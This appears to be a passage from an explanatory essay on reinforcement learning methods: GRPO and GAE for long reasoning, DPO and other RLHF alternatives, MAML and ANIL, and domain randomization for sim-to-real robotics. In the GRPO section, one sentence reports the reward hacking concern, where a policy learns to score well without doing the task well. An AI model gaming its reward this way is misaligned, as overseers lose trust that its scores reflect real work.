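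Suppose two of eight answers to a question are correct and get a reward of 1, while the others get 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so correct answers get an advantage of about +1.73 and wrong ones about −0.58. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage. This method has no value network, so it doesn't use GAE. However, it requires more sampling, and the model learns nothing from questions it always gets right or always gets wrong.

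GRPO keeps the rest of PPO. The formula in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) contains both the clipped ratio and a separate KL penalty for drifting from a reference model. DeepSeek used GRPO for *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a model that reasons at length before answering. The reward for its first version, R1-Zero, came from fixed rules that checked the answer and its format rather than from human preferences. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), DeepSeek avoided a neural reward model there because it "may suffer from reward hacking", meaning that the policy may learn to score well without doing the task well.

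Long reasoning is hard for GAE because the reward arrives only at the end. With λ at 0.95 and no discounting, the first token's advantage estimate gives the final δ a weight of about 0.14 in a 40-token summary and practically zero in a 1,000-token answer. The training signal for early tokens then has to come from the value network's estimates along the way, which may be poor.

*What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025) identifies this fading signal and a badly initialized value network as the two main reasons why PPO fails on long reasoning. Its remedy, VC-PPO, trains the value network before the policy starts to change, and calculates GAE separately for the two networks, with a λ suited to each. *VAPO* (2025) also adjusts λ to the length of each answer. Its developers report that it was the first method with a value network to outperform those without one on reasoning tasks. GAE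 therefore remains useful for language models, but the λ that worked for walking robots doesn't suit long answers.

Becker, Freymuth and colleagues (2025) returned to TRPO's explicit limit in *TROLL*, which replaces clipping with a KL limit on each token's probabilities. If an update goes too far, the method calculates the closest set of probabilities within the limit and trains the model towards it. A modern model may choose among more than 100,000 tokens, but five to ten of them usually hold over 99.99% of the probability, so the calculation can ignore the rest. Compared with clipping, the method raised success rates by roughly 3 to 10 percentage points on mathematics and 7 to 18 on programming. Some models learned steadily with it but failed entirely with clipping. These results suggest that the choice of limit still matters, even though Engstrom and colleagues found clipping itself fairly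 unimportant for simulated robots.

### Did RLHF need PPO?

The direct historical connection is mainly Schulman, who took the ideas from Abbeel's lab to OpenAI, where he was the first author of PPO and a co-author of the InstructGPT paper. Radford, another author of PPO, worked on the summarization study. Abbeel is not an author of the 2017 preference paper, the summarization study or the InstructGPT paper.

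Later methods show that one can learn from human preferences without PPO. Direct preference optimization (DPO), from 2023, starts from the reward with the drift penalty. The policy that maximizes it gives each answer a probability proportional to

starting model's probability × e^(reward / β)

Rearranging this gives the difference in reward between two answers in terms of the policy's probabilities. DPO puts that difference into the preference formula above and fits the policy directly to people's comparisons. It needs no separate reward model, no advantages and no new answers during training, so it uses neither TRPO nor GAE.

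Other alternatives stay closer to reinforcement learning. REINFORCE, a policy gradient method from 1992, makes answers with high rewards more probable. *REBEL* (2024) lists a clipping range and a GAE λ among its PPO settings for a summarization task, but neither for REINFORCE. In *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025), a method that learns the values of individual tokens was competitive with PPO on two standard datasets. All these methods keep some form of the drift penalty, which didn't come from Abbeel's lab.

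RLHF could probably have developed without TRPO and GAE, though OpenAI's version did descend from them. Simpler methods may work for language models because a language model can already write fluently when this training starts, unlike a robot that falls over at once. But the clipped ratio has outlasted PPO's value network. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) still defines GRPO with PPO's clipping, and the ratio being clipped comes from TRPO's surrogate objective.

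## How do MAML and domain randomization prepare a system for conditions it has not met?

A robot will eventually encounter a floor or an object unlike any in its training. MAML and domain randomization both prepare for this by training on many varied tasks or simulated worlds. Domain randomization aims for parameters that work in all of them immediately, while MAML aims for parameters that work after a little more training on the task the system faces.

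A model with a single parameter θ is enough to show the difference. Suppose there are two tasks, A and B, each with a loss (a measure of error, so lower is better):

loss A = ½θ², loss B = 1.5(θ − 1)²

In a simple example, task A is best solved at θ = 0 and task B at θ = 1, and B's loss is three times as steep. Domain randomization minimizes the sum of the two losses, which gives θ = 0.75. MAML minimizes the sum of each task's loss after one gradient step on that task. With a step size of 0.25, this gives θ = 0.25.

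| Starting point | Total loss before the step | Total loss after the step |
|---|---|---|
| θ = 0.75 (domain randomization) | 0.375 | 0.164 |
| θ = 0.25 (MAML) | 0.875 | 0.070 |

Because B is steep, one gradient step on B covers three quarters of the distance to its best value, while a step on A covers only a quarter. It is therefore better to start close to A, since one step will cover most of the distance if the task is B. The drawback is that the model is worse before it takes that step. MAML suits a system that can tolerate a few bad attempts, while a robot that has to get its first attempt right is better off starting at 0.75.

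### The two loops of MAML

Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, treat whole tasks the way ordinary training treats single examples. Each round of training goes as follows:

1. Sample a batch of tasks.
2. For each task i, calculate the gradient of its loss L_i on a few examples and take a step from the shared parameters: θ′_i = θ − α∇L_i(θ). This is the *inner loop*.
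3. Measure the loss of each adapted θ′_i on new examples from the same task.
4. Change the shared parameters so that these losses fall: θ ← θ − β∇ Σ L_i(θ′_i). This is the *outer loop*.

α and β are step sizes. The last step takes the gradient with respect to the original θ, so the adapted parameters are used only to measure how good a starting point θ was. After training, a new task needs only the inner loop. The method is "model-agnostic" because it works with any model that learns by gradient descent, as long as the loss is smooth enough.

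The outer loop is expensive because it has to differentiate through the inner step. With one parameter, the chain rule gives

outer gradient for task i = (1 − αL″_i(θ)) × L′_i(θ′_i)

where L′ and L″ are the first and second derivatives of the loss. In a network, L″ becomes a matrix of second derivatives. As in TRPO, the algorithm only needs the products of this matrix with particular vectors, but these require an extra pass through the network.

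*First-order MAML*, a version that needs less computation, leaves out the factor in brackets. In the two-task example it settles at θ = 0.5, with a total loss of 0.094 after the step, which is much better than 0.164 but not as good as full MAML's 0.070. The missing factor contained the information that B is the steeper task.

### Learning from one picture, or from twenty episodes

Finn and colleagues first tried MAML on sine waves of varying height and phase. A network trained with MAML could find the right curve from only five points, even when they all lay in one half of the range. A network pretrained on all the waves together could not adapt with so few points. Finn and colleagues attributed this to the contradictory outputs it had learned to produce. This is a more severe form of the problem with the compromise at θ = 0.75.

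The main image test used MiniImagenet, a set of photographs with 64 classes for training and 24 others for testing. In the "5-way 1-shot" version, the network sees one labeled picture from each of five new classes, then sorts other pictures into those classes. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

| Method | One picture per class | Five pictures per class |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pretraining and fine-tuning | 28.86% | 49.79% |
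| Matching networks | 43.56% | 55.31% |
| Meta-learner LSTM | 43.44% | 60.60% |
| First-order MAML | 48.07% | 63.15% |
| MAML | 48.70% | 63.11% |

Matching networks compare new pictures with the labeled ones, and the meta-learner LSTM learns its own update rule. MAML beat both with fewer parameters. Leaving out the second derivatives made almost no difference to the results (0.63 points, well within the margin of error of about 1.8) and made the network computation about a third faster. Finn and colleagues suggest that networks of this type are close to linear over short distances, so their second derivatives are often near zero, unlike those in the two-task example.

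The reinforcement learning tests used two simulated robots, a flat "cheetah" and a four-legged "ant". In some tasks the robot had to run at a speed chosen at random, and in others it had to run forward or backward. The inner loop used the plain policy gradient and the outer loop used TRPO. TRPO itself needs second derivatives, so combining the two exactly would have required third derivatives. The experiments used an approximation to avoid computing them.

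The MAML policies adapted after a single gradient step and did well after two or three. Most of these updates each used 20 episodes of 200 time steps, or 4,000 steps of simulation, whereas TRPO's hopper had needed 200 million to learn from scratch. Most of MAML's training happens beforehand, when the outer loop trains the starting parameters on a great many related tasks. Ordinary pretraining on the same tasks did much worse and was sometimes worse than starting from random parameters. This isn't so surprising when half the tasks reward running forward and the other half reward running backward.

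### Does MAML really learn to learn?

MAML might work because it finds parameters from which the whole network can change quickly, or because it finds good general-purpose features, so that a new task requires little change. Raghu, Raghu and colleagues (2019), in *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?*, tested these explanations by training networks with MAML in the usual way and then preventing some layers from adapting to new tasks.

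Freezing every layer except the last lowered accuracy from 46.9% to 46.3% on the one-picture test and from 63.1% to 61.0% on the five-picture test. The other layers barely changed even when they were allowed to adapt. The last layer has to adapt because the same output may stand for "dog" in one task and "airplane" in the next.

Raghu and colleagues then removed the inner loop from every layer but the last during training as well. This version, called ANIL ("almost no inner loop"), scored 46.7% and 61.5% on the same tests and matched or beat MAML on the cheetah tasks, while each round of training ran 1.7 times as fast. The original MAML paper had noted that adjusting mainly the top layer may be enough if the features suit many tasks.

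This criticism is more about why MAML works than whether it is useful. Raghu and colleagues also found that multitask training, a common alternative that doesn't tailor the network to each task, did worse than random features, so the way MAML trains still matters. Reusing features may be a weakness when the new task is very different from the training tasks. According to *Meta-ticket* (2022), a later method called BOIL, which adapts the body of the network in the inner loop instead of the last layer, beats both MAML and ANIL on datasets unlike the one used for training.

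### MAML after large language models

A large language model can learn a new task from its prompt, without any gradient step. If the prompt contains a few English words with their French translations, followed by another English word, the model can translate that word too. This *in-context learning* takes little compute because it leaves the parameters unchanged, as *Vintix* (2025) points out in applying the same idea to robots and other agents.

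*Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) describes in-context learning as a learning algorithm that the model acquires during pretraining, as a by-product of predicting the next token, so nobody has to build an inner loop for it. As with MAML, the new task must be at least somewhat related to the training tasks.

RL², an earlier method that Yan Duan, John Schulman, Abbeel and others introduced in 2016, is closer to in-context learning than MAML is. It trains a network with a memory that persists over several episodes of the same task. In use, the network adapts using its memory while its parameters stay fixed. Hoppmann and Scholz (2026), in *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, compare results for a simulated cheetah that has to run at a given speed. MAML reached an average reward of about −150, against about −25 for RL² and two later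 methods with memory. On tasks outside the training range, MAML's reward was between −400 and −500, while that of RL² was around −150. However, MAML was more reliable on some robot arm tasks, and RL² often stopped improving early.

MAML is still used where data are scarce and a large model would be excessive. Hoppmann and Scholz list medicine, biomass energy and detecting faults in bearings as examples. *Robust Neural Stimulation Response Modeling Through Meta-Learning and Pretraining* (2026) compared MAML with ordinary joint training, using the same network and training data. MAML predicted responses to neural stimulation better, however much calibration data was available.

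Some researchers have also used MAML to train language models. *Learning Dynamics of Meta-Learning in Small Model Pretraining* (2025) alternates next-token prediction with first-order MAML, and *Pico* (2025) reports that MAML improved perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, by 4–15%. The largest model in the first paper has 570 million parameters, about 1/300 as many as GPT-3, so it is unclear whether the gain would hold at the scale of current models.

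### Training on pictures that look nothing like reality

Domain randomization has no adaptation step. Simulated images are easy to produce, and the simulator has the exact position of every object, so labeling takes no extra work. But a network trained on these images may depend on details of the simulator's graphics and fail on real camera images. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, addressed this by making the simulation more varied rather than more realistic, hoping that real images would look like one more variation.

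Their network had to find an object on a table from a single camera image. This is supervised learning, with no trial and error. For each training picture, the researchers varied:

- the positions of all objects, and the number and shape of up to ten irrelevant ones
- the surfaces of the objects, table, floor, background and robot, each with a random color, a blend of two colors or a checker pattern
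- the number, position and type of lights
- the position, angle and field of view of the camera
- the amount and kind of noise in the image

Although no real table looks like these pictures, the network located real objects to within 1.5 cm on average, having never seen a real image with a labeled position. The test used 480 webcam pictures of eight simple shapes. The average error was about 1.0 cm for an object alone, 1.2 cm with other objects around it and 1.6 cm when another object partly hid it. In simulation the error was 0.3 to 0.5 cm, so some of the gap between simulator and reality remained.

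Tobin and colleagues then removed parts of the method one at a time, training each version on 20,000 pictures.

| Version | Object alone | Other objects present | Object partly hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 1.3 cm | 1.8 cm | 2.4 cm |
| No image noise | 1.4 cm | 1.9 cm | 2.4 cm |
| Fixed camera | 2.0 cm | 2.4 cm | 2.9 cm |
| No irrelevant objects in training | 1.5 cm | 7.2 cm | 7.4 cm |

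The network learned to ignore clutter only if its training had included clutter. Its accuracy fell sharply when it trained on fewer than 1,000 different sets of textures. With enough simulated pictures, it did not need to train first on ImageNet, a large collection of real photographs, although the researchers had expected that it would.

A Fetch robot using the two most reliable detectors picked up objects from clutter in 38 of 40 attempts. It also picked out a can of Spam from among other groceries in 9 of 10 attempts. Ordinary motion planning software controlled the arm, so only the vision was learned.

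Fereshteh Sadeghi and Sergey Levine had already used this idea in CAD2RL, where they trained a drone in varied simulated corridors and flew it through real ones. They used about 200 textures, most of them realistic, and the drone only had to avoid collisions. Tobin and colleagues used only unrealistic textures and showed that the method could be precise enough for grasping.

### Randomizing the physics

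A simulator's physics is also wrong in places, and randomization can help with those errors. Igor Mordatch and colleagues had trained a controller on slightly different physical models in 2015, and Rika Antonova and colleagues had randomized friction and delays to teach a robot to pivot a tool in its grip.

In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (2017), Xue Bin Peng, Marcin Andrychowicz, Wojciech Zaremba and Abbeel trained a simulated arm to push a puck to a target while varying 95 physical quantities, such as masses, friction and delays. On the real arm, a policy with memory succeeded in 89% of attempts, one without memory in 67%, and one trained without randomization in none.

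Memory helps because the policy can adjust to the conditions it encounters instead of using one compromise for all of them. If the puck slides further than expected, the policy can make the next push gentler. In the two-task example, a model that could infer from experience whether the task was A or B could use θ = 0 for one and θ = 1 for the other. Training a policy with memory on randomized physics is therefore close to RL², and it achieves some of what MAML is designed to do without a gradient step on the robot.

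OpenAI extended this approach to a human-like robot hand. In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018), PPO trained a policy with memory to turn a block to a requested position, using about 100 years of simulated experience. On the real hand, the policy completed a median of 13 turns in a row before dropping the block or getting stuck, while the median without randomization was zero. Although the network wasn't trained to estimate size, after it had handled a simulated block for five seconds, researchers could tell from its memory in 80% of cases whether the block was larger or smaller than average.

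For *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), OpenAI automated the choice of randomization ranges. Training began with a single simulated world, and the algorithm widened each range whenever the policy performed well at that range's current limits. The hand solved the hardest scrambles about 20% of the time and easier ones about 60%. A conventional program worked out which faces to turn, so the network only had to learn how to move the fingers.

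### Robots that walk

Randomized physics helped bring walking, TRPO's original test, from simulation to a real robot. In *Reinforcement Learning for Robust Parameterized Locomotion Control of Bipedal Robots*, Li, Cheng, Abbeel and colleagues (2021) trained policies for Cassie, a two-legged robot, entirely in simulation. With these policies, the real Cassie could follow commands for speed, height and turning, and was more robust than with traditional controllers, which rely on a careful model of the robot.

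Several of the same researchers, including Abbeel, later worked on running and jumping in *Reinforcement Learning for Versatile, Dynamic, and Robust Bipedal Locomotion Control* (2024), published in the International Journal of Robotics Research in 2025. Cassie ran 400 meters in 2 minutes and 34 seconds. The policy uses both a short and a long history of the robot's movements, which serves the same purpose as the memory in the robot hand.

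Training has also become much faster. In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025), Younggyo Seo, Abbeel and others trained humanoid robots to walk in 15 minutes on a single graphics card, with randomized physics, rough ground and random pushes. They used methods that can reuse old data instead of PPO, the usual choice for such work, so randomization doesn't depend on PPO.

### What randomization can't fix

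More variety in training makes a policy safer but can make it overly cautious. If a robot can't tell whether the floor is slippery, it has to walk as though it might be, taking short, slow steps even on a dry floor. Likewise, the compromise at θ = 0.75 isn't the best choice for either task. Memory reduces this loss of performance only when the robot can identify the conditions before a mistake becomes serious.

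Someone also has to choose the ranges. Tobin and colleagues placed the simulated camera by hand to match the real one, then moved it at random within a box of 10 × 5 × 10 cm. They kept the table's height fixed, so their network was ready for any color of table but not for a taller one. Hoppmann and Scholz call domain randomization "quite static" because it generates worlds without regard to what the policy can already do. OpenAI's automatic widening of the ranges addresses this, but a person still has to decide which quantities to vary.

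The hardest errors to randomize come from physics that the simulator leaves out. Tobin and colleagues mention wear, bending materials and play in the gears. Varying the friction of a rigid simulated fingertip doesn't reproduce the effects of softness, which a policy may need to account for to hold something securely. These omissions matter most for work with the hands, where almost everything depends on contact, and Tobin and colleagues left such tasks to future research.

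The gap between simulation and reality may matter more as robot training becomes more like language model training. In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, Vedder expects large-scale imitation followed by reinforcement learning in simulation, much the same order that Abbeel recommends. In the second stage, a robot can learn only what its simulator models roughly correctly.
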